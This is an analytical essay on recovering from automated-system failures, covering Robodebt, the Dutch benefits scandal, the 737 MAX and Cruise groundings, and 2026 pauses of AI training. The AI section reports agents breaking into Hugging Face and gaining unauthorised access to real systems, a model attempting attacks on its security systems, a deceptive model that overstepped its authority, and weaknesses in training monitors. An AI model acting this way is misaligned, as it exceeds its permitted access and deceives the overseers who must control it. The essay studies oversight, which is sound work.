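The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the agency stop recovering a debt while someone is disputing it, unless the law expressly allows it to continue. Waiting six months to collect a genuine debt of 5,200 dollars costs the state about 100 dollars in interest at 4% a year, while collecting a false debt can leave someone unable to pay the rent. People might dispute genuine debts to gain time, but quick reviews would limit that.

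### Finding people without waiting for complaints

A public body usually knows whom it took money from, so it can return the money without making people apply. Australia refunded about 381,000 people this way, and victims did not have to register for the 2021 settlement either.

Victims had to register for the new settlement. Under the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025), they would lose any right to compensation if they did not register by 6 March 2026. The court later admitted people who registered by mid-May. According to SBS, about 125,000 people registered, at most 29% of the 433,000 with unlawful debts. One objector told the court that many victims were poor or vulnerable and unlikely to realise they had to act.

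Asking people to come forward is defensible when only they know what the debt did to their health. The case is much weaker for the 1,750-dollar payment, which requires no evidence from the victim and depends on records the government already holds. Cost may partly explain why people must come forward for that payment too. Paying it to all 381,000 people who lost money would cost about 667 million dollars, well above the 475 million available, though some of them qualify only for the smaller payment. Any compensation left over goes back to the government.

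### Making the state prove its case

Both systems raised debts against people because paperwork was missing. Robodebt treated a person who did not answer a letter much like one who had admitted hiding income. Leaving the burden of proof with the department would have been fairer and more accurate, because it had legal powers to get records from employers. Recipients could only ask former employers for their records, and some of those employers had gone out of business.

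Compensation claims raise the same question. Another objector to the Australian settlement pointed out that victims must prove psychiatric harm from a time when many could not afford to see a doctor. The fixed payments don't require this proof, but a person with a serious illness and no medical records may have to settle for 1,750 dollars.

Lowering the standard of proof can also lead a government to compensate people it did not wrong. Welingelichte Kringen's *Gezin dat helemaal geen slachtoffer toeslagenschandaal was kreeg toch 7 ton*, which summarises reporting by the newspaper NRC, describes a Dutch family that received about 690,000 euros. The government had assumed that the tax authority stopped their benefit without warning. In 2026 a court found from the authority's records that it had repeatedly written to the family to ask for evidence and had not treated them with bias. NRC reports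 that thousands of other parents may have received compensation because of the same mistaken assumption.

This doesn't show that victims should carry the burden of proof, because the letters were in the state's own records, which government auditors did not examine until 2025. A state that accepts the burden also has to search its files before it pays large sums, but it could pay a modest amount immediately.

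### Inquiries and people who can say no

An inquiry's success depends on its powers as well as its independence. The Ombudsman was independent of the departments that ran Robodebt, but they misled him. The Royal Commission obtained the departments' documents, and the compensation that followed was more than four times the first settlement. The Commission also recommended a legal duty on departments to help the Ombudsman's investigations.

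Finding individuals responsible has taken longer. The Royal Commission referred people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (2026), which began investigating them only in April 2025 and published its report in March 2026. Cassandra Goldie, head of the Australian Council of Social Service, told The Independent in 2025 that nobody who designed or authorised the scheme had been held to account.

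Someone with authority to reverse a decision can correct errors much sooner than an inquiry can. Robodebt removed most of that authority. A whistleblower said in January 2017 that officers were not allowed to check the software's results against evidence people had already supplied. Tribunal members could reverse a decision, but only in the individual case they were hearing. The Dutch case complicates this, because officials made many of the decisions there and applied a harsh rule that the courts supported.

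An official needs the power to correct a single case, and someone more senior needs the power to suspend the rule when the same correction keeps recurring. The Royal Commission recommended a system for bringing important tribunal decisions to senior officials' attention. With such a system, a few dozen rulings against averaging might have been enough to end the practice.

### When redress becomes a second breach

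People who seek redress have to depend again on the state that harmed them. They fill in its forms, wait for its decisions and supply evidence it may reject. If it misses its own deadlines, they have another reason to think it unreliable. Because officials now know about the harm, a delay can look like a failure of integrity rather than competence.

The Dutch redress scheme has repeatedly run into delays. Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* reports that in September 2026 a foundation handling one of the two quicker routes was settling about 300 claims a month. It needed to settle at least 675 a month to meet the government's target of making every eligible parent an offer by the end of 2027. At 300 a month, the work would last until mid-2029. Palmen, the lawyer who wrote the 2017 memo, was by then the junior minister in charge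 of redress, and she set up a task force to speed up the work.

Moving people to a quicker route can shift the delay to that route. In *De opnieuw opgelopen vertraging bij de hersteloperatie toeslagen*, the Dutch MP Moinat (2026) asked about parents who were waiting 180 days before the foundation took up their claims. Delays also cause further delays, because some parents won't sign an agreement on extra damage until the government has decided their objection to the main assessment. Enneking (2026) reports in *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken* that the government proposed a law in October 2026 that would set out the steps and deadlines more clearly.

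Some disputes are about who counts as a victim. The children of the mother whose wages the authority seized had received between 6,000 and 8,000 euros each and sued for more. On 25 November 2026 a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to them too, because the state could have foreseen what the recoveries would do to the family. The court called the case exceptional, so other children can't simply rely on it. A week later, Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti put parliamentary questions to the government about the ruling (*Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, 2026).

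It is hard to compensate people both quickly and accurately. Carefully assessing each case produced the 15-year queue, while fixed sums are faster but give some people too little and pay others who were never wronged. Reclaiming a mistaken payment years later would put a family through much the same experience again. A public body could reduce the harm by paying the undisputed amount while it resolves the rest.

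### What a survey could show

National surveys of trust in government include too few victims to show whether those victims have regained trust. A random survey of 1,000 adults would include about 20 people with unlawful Robodebts in Australia, which has roughly 20 million adults, and about three of the recognised parents in the Netherlands, which has about 14.5 million. Even if all of them had lost all trust, the national figure would fall by about two percentage points in Australia and 0.3 in the Netherlands. Both changes are within the usual margin of error for a survey of that size.

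A larger fall in trust could come from people who had only read about the scandal, or from an election or a recession in the same year. Researchers would learn more by surveying the victims themselves at intervals and comparing them with similar people whom the system had not affected. The researchers would have to find victims who never applied for redress, since they may be the most distrustful.

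Four in five Dutch parents with extra damage choose the foundation over the online route, although Hart van Nederland reports that the online route can produce an offer within a month and the foundation takes about three months. They may distrust a government website. But the foundation also lets them tell their story to someone, and many may want that more than a quick offer, even if they trust the government.

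### People who cannot withdraw

A public body can't treat a return to normal use as evidence that it has regained trust. Customers whose bank's fraud software keeps blocking their card can change banks, but people who need income support have to keep claiming it from the same government whether or not they trust it. Under Robodebt, the department could also take money from people's benefits and tax refunds without their cooperation.

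People can still withhold cooperation in smaller ways, such as by not volunteering information, not calling about a change in their circumstances, or giving up a benefit they are entitled to. None of these is a clear sign of distrust. A fall in claims, for example, may just mean more people have found work.

Distrust may also be the right response. In 2017, a person with irregular work who received a Robodebt letter had good reason to assume the debt was wrong, and anyone who believed the government's assurances was mistaken. A campaign to restore confidence then would have made people easier to harm.

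A public body would do better to keep people safe even if they don't trust it. If a claimant can easily challenge a debt and keep their money in the meantime, their trust in the software that produced the debt matters much less. The Royal Commission recommended a clear way to seek review of automated decisions, explanations in plain language, published rules that outside experts can examine, and a body with power to audit the systems. The government says it has accepted 56 recommendations, fully or in principle.

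Distrust can still harm the people who feel it. Services Australia told victims about the new settlement by post, email, text message or through their government online account. The department had sent Robodebt letters by post and through the same online accounts. Someone who dreaded those messages and left this one unopened could have missed the deadline and lost the compensation. Paying people automatically, wherever the records allow it, lets them get redress without having to trust the body that wronged them.

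## Who should decide that a withdrawn system may return?

In the plan for the benefits office, someone independent of the repair team approves the software's full return. That person could be a colleague from another department or an official from a regulator. Aviation regulators decide whether a grounded airliner may fly again, while AI companies mostly decide for themselves whether to bring back a system they have withdrawn.

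| | Boeing 737 MAX | Cruise's driverless taxis | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who stopped it | National regulators, in March 2019 | California's regulators, in October 2023 | OpenAI paused some training in summer 2026 and again in September | Anthropic paused some testing and training in summer 2026 |
| Who set the conditions for return | Each country's regulator | The regulators | OpenAI | Anthropic |
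| What evidence they required | New software, test flights and pilot training | Proof that Cruise had met the regulators' requirements | OpenAI's own tests of its models and safeguards | New monitoring and, for some training, a manual review |
| What followed | It returned to US service in 2020 and to Chinese service in 2023 | The driverless service never returned to California | Training restarted in August and on 1 October | Most of the work had restarted by 31 August |

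### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed their noses down. After the first crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) warned pilots and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. In December 2018, three months before the second crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix the fleet could have about 15 fatal crashes over some 45 years, or one every three years on average.

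China grounded the aircraft the next day and the EU a day after that. The FAA followed on 13 March, after most of the world had acted. The FAA was an outside regulator with the power to ground the aircraft and an estimate of the danger, yet it had judged the risk acceptable for a few more months.

The FAA was also less independent than it appeared. It had delegated much of the aircraft's certification work to Boeing employees. An international panel of aviation authorities concluded in October 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess it independently. Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement with US prosecutors that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

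The FAA took more control over the return. It required new software that compares two sensors instead of relying on one, and that pilots can always overpower. Airlines had to train pilots in simulators and test-fly each stored aircraft before it carried passengers. Boeing had long argued that pilots who already flew older 737s didn't need simulator training, and changed its position only in January 2020. The FAA also took back the job of certifying each new 737 MAX as it left the factory.

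Boeing wanted the 737 MAX back in service much sooner than 18 November 2020, when the FAA cleared it after 20 months on the ground. In December 2019 the FAA's head, Steve Dickson, had told the company that its timetable was unrealistic and that it seemed to be pressing the agency to hurry.

Before the crashes, other regulators had largely accepted the FAA's certification of Boeing aircraft. This time Canada and the EU ran their own reviews and test flights. Brazil cleared the aircraft a week after the FAA, and Canada and the EU followed in January 2021. China approved the changes in December 2021, but its airlines didn't resume passenger flights until January 2023.

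The regulators agreed on the software but disagreed on some other points. Canada and the EU, unlike the FAA, let crews cut the power to a false stall warning that could distract them. The EU also temporarily barred the aircraft from certain high-precision landings. These extra reviews delayed the aircraft's return in Europe by two months and gave passengers the judgement of authorities that had not approved the original design.

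An approval covers only what the regulator examined. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight because bolts were missing, and the FAA grounded 171 aircraft. The 2020 review had dealt with MCAS and pilot training, so it did not guarantee that Boeing would assemble later aircraft properly.

### Cruise and the missing part of the story

Cruise, which General Motors (GM) controlled, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On 2 October 2023, another car knocked a pedestrian into the path of one of these taxis, which hit her and dragged her about 20 feet.

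Cruise staff met California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) the next day and played a video of the collision. The DMV later said that the video had ended before the dragging, and that it had learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise said it had shown the whole recording. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. The state's Public Utilities Commission, which licenses taxi services, suspended Cruise's taxi permit the same day.

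Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that staff had intended to show officials the video without explaining it. A poor internet connection may have kept the officials from seeing all of it clearly. But more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the meeting with the DMV, and nobody at the meeting mentioned it. The firm blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators, and found no intention to deceive. In November 2024, however, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal safety investigation.

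For three weeks, the DMV let Cruise keep operating on the basis of an incomplete account. Once it knew the rest, it had to decide whether the cars were safe and whether it could believe what Cruise told it about them. In November 2023, Cruise recalled 950 cars to install new software, which could address the safety problem but couldn't show that the company's next report would be complete.

The DMV set no date for lifting the suspension and gave Cruise a list of steps to take before it could get its permits back. Cruise replaced its chief executive, agreed to report more to the federal safety regulator and, in 2024, put cars back on the road with human drivers. It never regained its driverless permits in California. GM stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024.

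Cruise agreed to pay the Commission, the safety regulator and federal prosecutors a total of about 2.1 million dollars in penalties. GM had spent more than 10 billion dollars on Cruise, so losing permission to operate mattered far more than the fines. The incomplete disclosure was probably not the only reason for the closure, since GM cited growing competition and the cost of expanding. But Cruise's competitor Waymo kept its permits and expanded during the year Cruise spent trying to return.

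### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic are US companies that develop AI models, including agents that carry out long tasks on their own. During a security test in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems.

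For two weeks, OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for succeeding at a task. It held its largest planned run for longer. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that before restarting that run, OpenAI required smaller runs to test the safeguards and provide more evidence that the models behaved as intended. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the large run restarted on 28 August under stricter requirements, while some small experimental runs remained on hold.

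OpenAI also released evidence about Astra, the first model it had placed in its highest category of cybersecurity risk. It gave models very hard tasks and watched whether they attacked the surrounding security systems instead. An older model without its usual safeguards attempted an attack in 56% of the tests, and Astra attempted none. As with shadow running, the strength of this evidence depends on the number of tests. It also depends on whether Astra could tell that it was being tested.

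On 20 September, an OpenAI research model gained limited access to the internet during training, and the company paused work on its most capable models. During the pause, it used teams of agents to look for ways out of its research systems and fixed the flaws they found. OpenAI restarted training on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It announced the restart on 23 October.

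METR and Redwood Research, two non-profits that evaluate AI safety, examined OpenAI's internal monitoring between 21 July and 11 August and found several weaknesses. OpenAI told them it had since patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* reports that the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

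Anthropic stopped outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models, briefly stopped its own, and paused its riskier training environments (sets of tasks and the programs that score them) for several weeks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August 2026, sets out the conditions for restarting. Outside testers had to commit to precautions such as confirming before each test that the model is properly isolated. By then, most training had restarted with a new monitor that can block an agent's action, while some environments were still waiting for a manual review and others for a better version of the monitor. Anthropic was planning an independent review with METR but didn't wait for it before restarting.

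Anthropic had already tried a strict internal procedure for return. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month, withdrew more than 10% of them because of flaws, and required each repaired one to pass a new review. But it later found that staff had wrongly dismissed some automated warnings as false alarms and left flawed environments in use. It also acknowledged that its checks before release had not revealed how badly its models could behave.

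The two companies applied different standards. In mid-August, while OpenAI was holding back its largest run, Anthropic said its most capable models would not need a pause if the safeguards in its 186-page report were followed, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Either company may have been right about its own models, but outsiders had no common test for checking this.

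### Safety cases

OpenAI now wants a written argument for safety before its most advanced training continues. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extends the idea to decisions about developing a model as well as deploying it.

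In a safety case for the repaired benefits software, the office might claim that the software decides simple applications with an error rate below 5%. Engineers would support this with the results of shadow running and list their assumptions, for example that the benefit rules haven't changed. If Parliament then changed the rules, the evidence would no longer support the claim, and the office would have to make its case again. If the office only announced that engineers had fixed the fault, nobody could tell from the announcement when that stopped being true.

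OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published three days before the October restart, calls full safety cases an aspiration and offers initial guidelines. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes the procedure:

1. The training team writes its case, covering the model's behaviour, the barriers that contain it and the monitoring.
2. Another member of staff writes a dissenting report that looks for holes in the case, and the team has to answer it.
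3. Senior leaders review the case. They include the head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run.
4. If a new problem undermines the case, the company pauses every run that depends on it.

A board committee can see the documents, and auditors should get enough access to check them. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) adds that a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to employee use, and again before public release.

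The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks that board members and technical staff should have vetoes too, so that the power doesn't rest with one level of management. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, he also doubts that the whole list would amount to a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI.

Arithmetic supports his point about who holds the vetoes. Suppose each of three reviewers would reject an unsound case 60% of the time. If they judge independently, at least one of them vetoes 94% of unsound cases. If they all rely on the same evidence and face the same pressures, the figure could be as low as 60%. More vetoes also block more sound cases. If each reviewer wrongly rejects 10% of sound cases, three independent reviewers block 27% of them.

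### Should the operator decide?

The operator usually knows the system best. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to OpenAI for three weeks. The researchers found real weaknesses, but they could hardly have learned everything OpenAI's engineers knew. The FAA had delegated work to Boeing for the same reason.

Operators can also act faster. For its most serious alerts, OpenAI expects staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. An outside regulator could not act that quickly. Speed also matters when a system returns to service. When the UK's flight-planning software failed in 2023, NATS resumed automatic processing an hour after a successful test. If NATS had needed to wait a day for outside approval, airlines would have cancelled many more flights.

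The main objection to letting the operator decide is that it pays for any delay, while others bear much of the harm from a premature return. Suppose another month of testing would cost the operator 10 million and would certainly reveal any remaining fault. Returning the system with a fault would cause 200 million in losses, of which the operator would pay 50 million. If the chance of a fault is *p*, the operator saves money on average by returning the system at once if 50*p* is less than 10, or *p* is below 20%. Counting everyone's losses, returning it at once is worthwhile only if *p* is below 5%. Between 5% and 20%, an operator that follows its own interests will return the system too soon.

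OpenAI and Anthropic have such interests. Axios noted in August that both were preparing to sell shares to the public, and that their different approaches to safety could lead to different release schedules. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI expected its new safeguards to increase the computing needed for parts of its training by an average of 20%.

Self-interest doesn't explain every bad decision, though. The grounding cost Boeing more than 20 billion dollars, so it had a strong financial reason to avoid a second crash. Operators can also decide against their own interests. In September OpenAI cancelled the release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and overstepped its authority more often.

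A regulator can instead be too cautious. In the same example, suppose the public would blame the regulator for the full 200 million if the system failed, but its own share of the cost of delay is only 1 million. It would then demand another month of testing unless *p* were below 0.5%, and would hold back many systems worth using. Published conditions and a deadline for the decision would make this less likely.

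The stronger argument for an outsider is credibility. An approval, like the announcement of a fix, means little if it would have been given regardless. But the outsider needs both access and the freedom to report findings. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes the terms METR and Redwood accepted. OpenAI escorted their researchers on site and received a 61-page report. The public got a broad summary, from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information. The evaluators could not independently disclose what had been removed.

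Different parties should therefore hold the power to stop a system and the power to bring it back. Both the operator and a regulator should always be able to stop the system immediately. Who should approve its return depends largely on who would suffer from a mistake and whether they could see it. The benefits office could safely restart its own software after a half-hour server failure. But if the software had wrongly refused hundreds of people, or managers had concealed the refusals, someone outside the office should see the raw test results and approve the return. The Cruise case shows why that person also needs a way to get the facts without relying on what the operator chooses to mention.

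### What the rules require

The EU's AI Act puts most of the responsibility on the provider, the company that supplies an AI system. Providers of "high-risk" systems, which include AI used to decide who gets public benefits, must monitor them after release and correct, disable, withdraw or recall any that no longer meet the Act's requirements. They must report a serious incident to national authorities within 15 days of learning about it, within 10 days if someone has died, and within two days if it seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. They must also investigate the incident, and before telling the authorities they may not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause.

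An authority can order a provider to correct or withdraw a dangerous system, and can restrict the system if the provider doesn't comply. But for most high-risk uses, including benefits, the provider itself assesses whether the system meets the requirements, even after a substantial change. So the law lets an outsider stop such a system but doesn't generally require one to approve its return. Software that only applies rules written by people, as Robodebt's averaging did, would probably fall outside the Act.

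These duties have not started yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as lifts and medical devices.

The Act treats the most powerful general-purpose models separately, and their developers already have to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets this law and a similar one in California, covers released models and only some risks from internal use. The framework may not cover a fault in a model still in training. California requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury, but it doesn't make them wait for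 permission to restart.

Illinois has a law on AI audits. An audit alone is a weaker check than an approval, because a system can stay in use even after an auditor reports that the company broke its own rules.

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed an accord with the White House. According to the Associated Press, it provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, including METR, and said this met its commitments under the accord. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of an earlier pledge by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to give outside evaluators the same access as employees.

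Some people don't want companies to make this decision themselves. In late September, Florida's attorney general asked a court to halt the development of OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, until a third party has approved the company's safeguards. OpenAI's leaders have since proposed that every developer should have to prove its safeguards are adequate before its models pass an agreed level of capability. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), they did not specify how this would be enforced or what role governments would play.

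## Do organisations learn from these failures, and does resilience engineering help?

Organisations write down the lessons of a failure more reliably than they act on them. Resilience engineering offers several ways to learn more, but very little evidence shows that its methods make failures rarer or recoveries faster.

### Asking why an action made sense

In a traditional review of a failure, investigators often look for the person who made the mistake. Resilience engineers ask why each action seemed reasonable to the person who took it, given what they knew. Suppose the official who approved the benefits office's faulty update had skipped a test because it had given false alarms for months and a new benefits law was due to start that week. A reviewer who knows that the update changed 280 decisions would probably see carelessness. If managers discipline the official and change nothing else,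 the next official will face the same unreliable test and similar deadlines.

Software companies call this kind of review a "blameless postmortem". One argument for it is that people hide things when they are afraid. *Strategies and tools to learn from work that goes well within healthcare*, a systematic review, describes under-reporting of medical errors as very common and links it partly to a culture of shame and blame. *Seeking systems-based facilitators of safety and healthcare resilience* adds that hospitals that do investigate often apply remedies to the individuals involved.

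### Reporting near misses in confidence

A near miss in the benefits office might be a wrongful refusal that a caseworker catches just before it goes out. Because nobody is harmed, people outside the office learn of it only if the caseworker reports it.

The best-known scheme for collecting such reports is the US Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run for the FAA since 1976. Pilots, controllers and others describe close calls and their own mistakes, and NASA removes their names before sharing the reports. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes. NASA can't suspend a pilot's licence, so pilots have less reason to fear being honest in their reports.

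The number of reports is a poor measure of how safe an organisation is. Suppose the office has 30 near misses a month and staff report a tenth of them, or three. The office then introduces confidential reporting and fixes some of the causes. Near misses fall to 20 a month, but staff now report half of them. Managers see ten reports instead of three and may conclude that safety has got much worse.

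Collecting reports also achieves nothing if nobody uses them. *Experience of learning from everyday work in daily safety huddles* says that healthcare has put too much effort into gathering reports and too little into learning from them. According to a review cited in *Resilience in a prehospital setting*, reporting systems in emergency care are promising if they make people less afraid to report and give them feedback.

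### Blame, accountability and "just culture"

People harmed by a failure often want someone to answer for it. A review that promises not to blame anyone can look to them like a cover-up, especially if it is confidential. Victims of Robodebt would have had good reason to object if the only inquiry had asked why averaging incomes seemed sensible to officials at the time.

The usual compromise is a "just culture", which the psychologist James Reason popularised in the 1990s. Under it, organisations protect people who make honest mistakes and punish those who are reckless or conceal what they did. To tell these apart, managers often ask whether a colleague with similar training would have done the same in that situation. A just culture would probably protect the official who skipped the unreliable test, but it would not protect the officials who concealed information about Robodebt from the Ombudsman.

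A serious weakness of this test is that it excuses everyone when a whole department has got used to a bad practice, because any colleague would have done the same. It also works best for a single action by a junior employee. Nobody would think to apply it to the minister who set a savings target or the manager who abolished the job of checking records.

Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher who wrote a book on just culture, stresses that it matters who decides which conduct is acceptable. Managers who judge a caseworker's mistake may have caused it by giving the caseworker too many files. They also know the outcome, and a shortcut looks much worse after it has harmed someone.

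An organisation can ease the conflict between learning and accountability by running two separate inquiries. One collects confidential accounts to learn what went wrong, and the other gathers its own evidence to decide who should answer for the harm. Claimants should get an explanation and compensation without waiting for either inquiry to find a culprit. But if the second inquiry can demand the first one's interviews, staff will say less the next time.

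### Rehearsed failures and ordinary work

Waiting for failures is a slow and harmful way to learn, so some organisations cause small ones on purpose. Software engineers call this chaos engineering. Netflix made it famous with Chaos Monkey, a program that switches off the company's servers at random during working hours, when engineers are there to respond. In a typical experiment, engineers choose a measure of normal service, predict how a particular fault will change it, introduce the fault on a small scale and stop if the damage spreads.

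The benefits office could rehearse an outage by disconnecting its payroll feed for an hour. It shouldn't rehearse wrongful refusals on real claimants, but it could put a known fault into a copy of the software and see how long the auditors take to notice. A rehearsal tests only the faults somebody has thought of, but it can reveal weaknesses in the response that would matter whatever the cause. If NATS had rehearsed losing its flight-planning software on a public holiday, it might have discovered how long its on-call engineer took to reach the site, even if nobody had imagined the flight plan that caused the shutdown.

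Studying ordinary work is the practice most closely associated with Hollnagel. He calls the conventional effort to reduce what goes wrong "Safety-I" and his own approach, learning from what goes right, "Safety-II". In the benefits office, a researcher watching a normal morning might notice a clerk quietly correcting bad records before the software reads them. Incident investigators would probably learn about this work only after managers had abolished the clerk's post and the uncorrected records had caused an incident.

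### Do organisations use the lessons?

In *Learning From Lessons Learned*, Sillito and Pope (2024) studied what software companies do after a failure. Their preliminary findings come from seven interviews and 13 public incident reports from companies such as GitHub, Cloudflare and Slack. The reports listed 50 lessons, 29 of which had at least one planned action. Companies may have recorded actions for some of the other 21 elsewhere, or meant those lessons only to guide future decisions.

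Even when a team plans an action after a failure, it may never carry it out. One interviewee thought it unreasonable to expect a team to complete everything it had planned. The paper also describes a team at a large technology company that reviewed a failure affecting millions of users. A change to the system's settings had triggered the failure, and the team's main lesson was "configuration is code". The engineers were frustrated that such changes kept causing trouble, so over lunch they designed a tool to manage them. One of them sent the design to management, but five years later work on the tool had not started.

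Lessons also tend to stay where people learned them. One engineer said that perhaps one incident report every two or three weeks was worth reading, but he had no time to go through them all to find it. The reports usually dealt with one incident at a time, which can hide a common cause. After several bad software releases, one manager had her engineers read all the reports together and list how their test system differed from the real one. Acting on a lesson can also cause new incidents, as another interviewee had seen.

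One of the 50 lessons is relevant to fallbacks. When a company's automation failed, its staff struggled to restore the service by hand. The company concluded that automating routine tasks had eroded people's knowledge, and it planned one action in response.

Sillito and Pope conclude that recording a lesson doesn't necessarily mean an organisation has learned it. The benefits office could check by putting last year's fault into a copy of the software and seeing whether the new safeguards detect it.

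Healthcare has a longer record, but it is hard to interpret. *Learning does not just happen* reports that the share of hospital patients affected by adverse events has stayed at 5% to 10% despite two decades of safety work, and suggests that traditional methods of learning from error may be inadequate. But hospitals may now treat sicker patients or detect more of the harm, which could hide an improvement. The rate might also have risen without those methods.

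### What AI incident databases capture

Organisations can also learn from other people's failures. The AI Incident Database, which opened to the public in 2020, collects cases, largely from news reports, in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm. The OECD, an association of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that automatically searches the news for incidents. An office about to buy fraud-detection software can use these collections to see how similar software has failed elsewhere.

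Incident databases are much less useful for judging how common a failure is, because they don't usually record how many organisations use each system. Suppose a database lists ten incidents for one product and two for another. If 1,000 offices use the first product and 20 use the second, the rates are 1% and 10%, so the product with fewer incidents has the higher rate.

They also depend on somebody noticing a failure and making it public. A single wrongful refusal rarely makes the news, and neither does a fault that a caseworker catches. When Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, a database could record the incidents. It could not have recorded the automated warnings that Anthropic's staff had wrongly dismissed until the company chose to mention them. An AI equivalent of aviation's confidential reporting would have to collect reports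 from companies' employees, who would need to believe that it protected them.

### The Resilience Assessment Grid

Hollnagel's Resilience Assessment Grid is the field's main attempt to measure an organisation's resilience. Staff answer a series of questions about each of the four potentials, and their answers are plotted on radar charts. Managers can then see which potential is weakest, and they can repeat the survey later.

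*Measuring Resilience Potentials* (2020) reports a survey of 26 middle managers and supervisors at an Australian road-transport company with over 600 employees. Fifteen returned the 29-question survey. They answered yes to 83.3% of the questions on learning, 77% on responding, 52.9% on anticipating and 41.3% on monitoring.

The managers answered "unknown" to 57.8% of the questions about monitoring, and hardly anyone answered no, so the low score doesn't mean that the company failed to monitor. The researchers suggest that the managers either did not understand the questions or did not know what the company did. The remedy could be as simple as telling them what it does.

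The high score for learning needs just as careful an interpretation. All 15 managers agreed that the company learned from things that went wrong, but a software company could truthfully say the same and still have no plan for 21 of its 50 lessons. The study did not compare the scores with accidents or recovery times, so nobody can tell whether a company that scores 83% recovers better than one that scores 40%.

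Some healthcare workers have found the questions themselves hard to understand. Dirkx (2025), in *The Resilience Analysis Grid in Healthcare*, asked healthcare workers whether they could answer Hollnagel's original questions and whether the questions seemed relevant. Of the 32 people who began the survey, 18 answered enough to be counted and 11 finished. Most of those who stayed rated the questions favourably, but seven others contacted Dirkx to explain why they had not completed the survey, and all said the questions were too hard to understand. For five of the ten monitoring questions, fewer than half of the respondents agreed that they could answer.

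Hollnagel intended each organisation to adapt the questions, but users had little guidance on how to do so, according to *Using the Resilience Assessment Grid to Analyse and Improve Organisational Resilience (2022)*, which describes a version for a hospital ward. Adapting the questions also makes organisations harder to compare, because a score of 70% means different things at a hospital and a benefits office if each writes its own questions.

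### Measuring the resilience of AI agents

Researchers can test AI agents much more thoroughly than they can test organisations, because they can give an agent the same task and disturbance hundreds of times. *Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System*, the 2026 study of simulated household tasks, compared ten existing methods. It also used its measures to find weaknesses in an agent, then changed the agent and tested it again.

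| What the change was meant to improve | Recovery cost | Share of the task completed in the stress tests |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery | 59.1 to 33.7 (better) | 89% to 82% (worse) |
| Stability | 51.0 to 43.0 (better) | 90% to 75% (worse) |
| Graceful extensibility | 36.7 to 99.6 (worse) | 83% to 92% (better) |

These results fit Woods's view that strengthening one kind of resilience can weaken another. The agent that coped best with stress had nearly three times the recovery cost. The unmodified agent's recovery cost varied from 36.7 to 59.1 across the three comparisons, so the smaller changes may mean little.

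No method did best on every measure. ReAct had the lowest recovery cost but succeeded in only 38.5% of its tasks, so a buyer who looked at recovery cost alone would choose badly. The study had no human users, and the researchers say they still need to find out whether the results carry over to physical robots.

### Leveson's objections to Safety-II

Nancy Leveson, Hollnagel's co-editor in 2006, calls his later approach, Safety-II, "a giant step backward" in *Safety III* (Leveson, 2020). She accepts that resilience and adaptability are worthwhile goals, but argues that engineers have to build them into the whole system and that Safety-II concentrates instead on how human operators behave.

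Leveson calls Hollnagel's account of Safety-I a straw man. He attributes to conventional safety work the assumption that designers can foresee everything that might go wrong. She writes that in 40 years she has never met an engineer who believed this.

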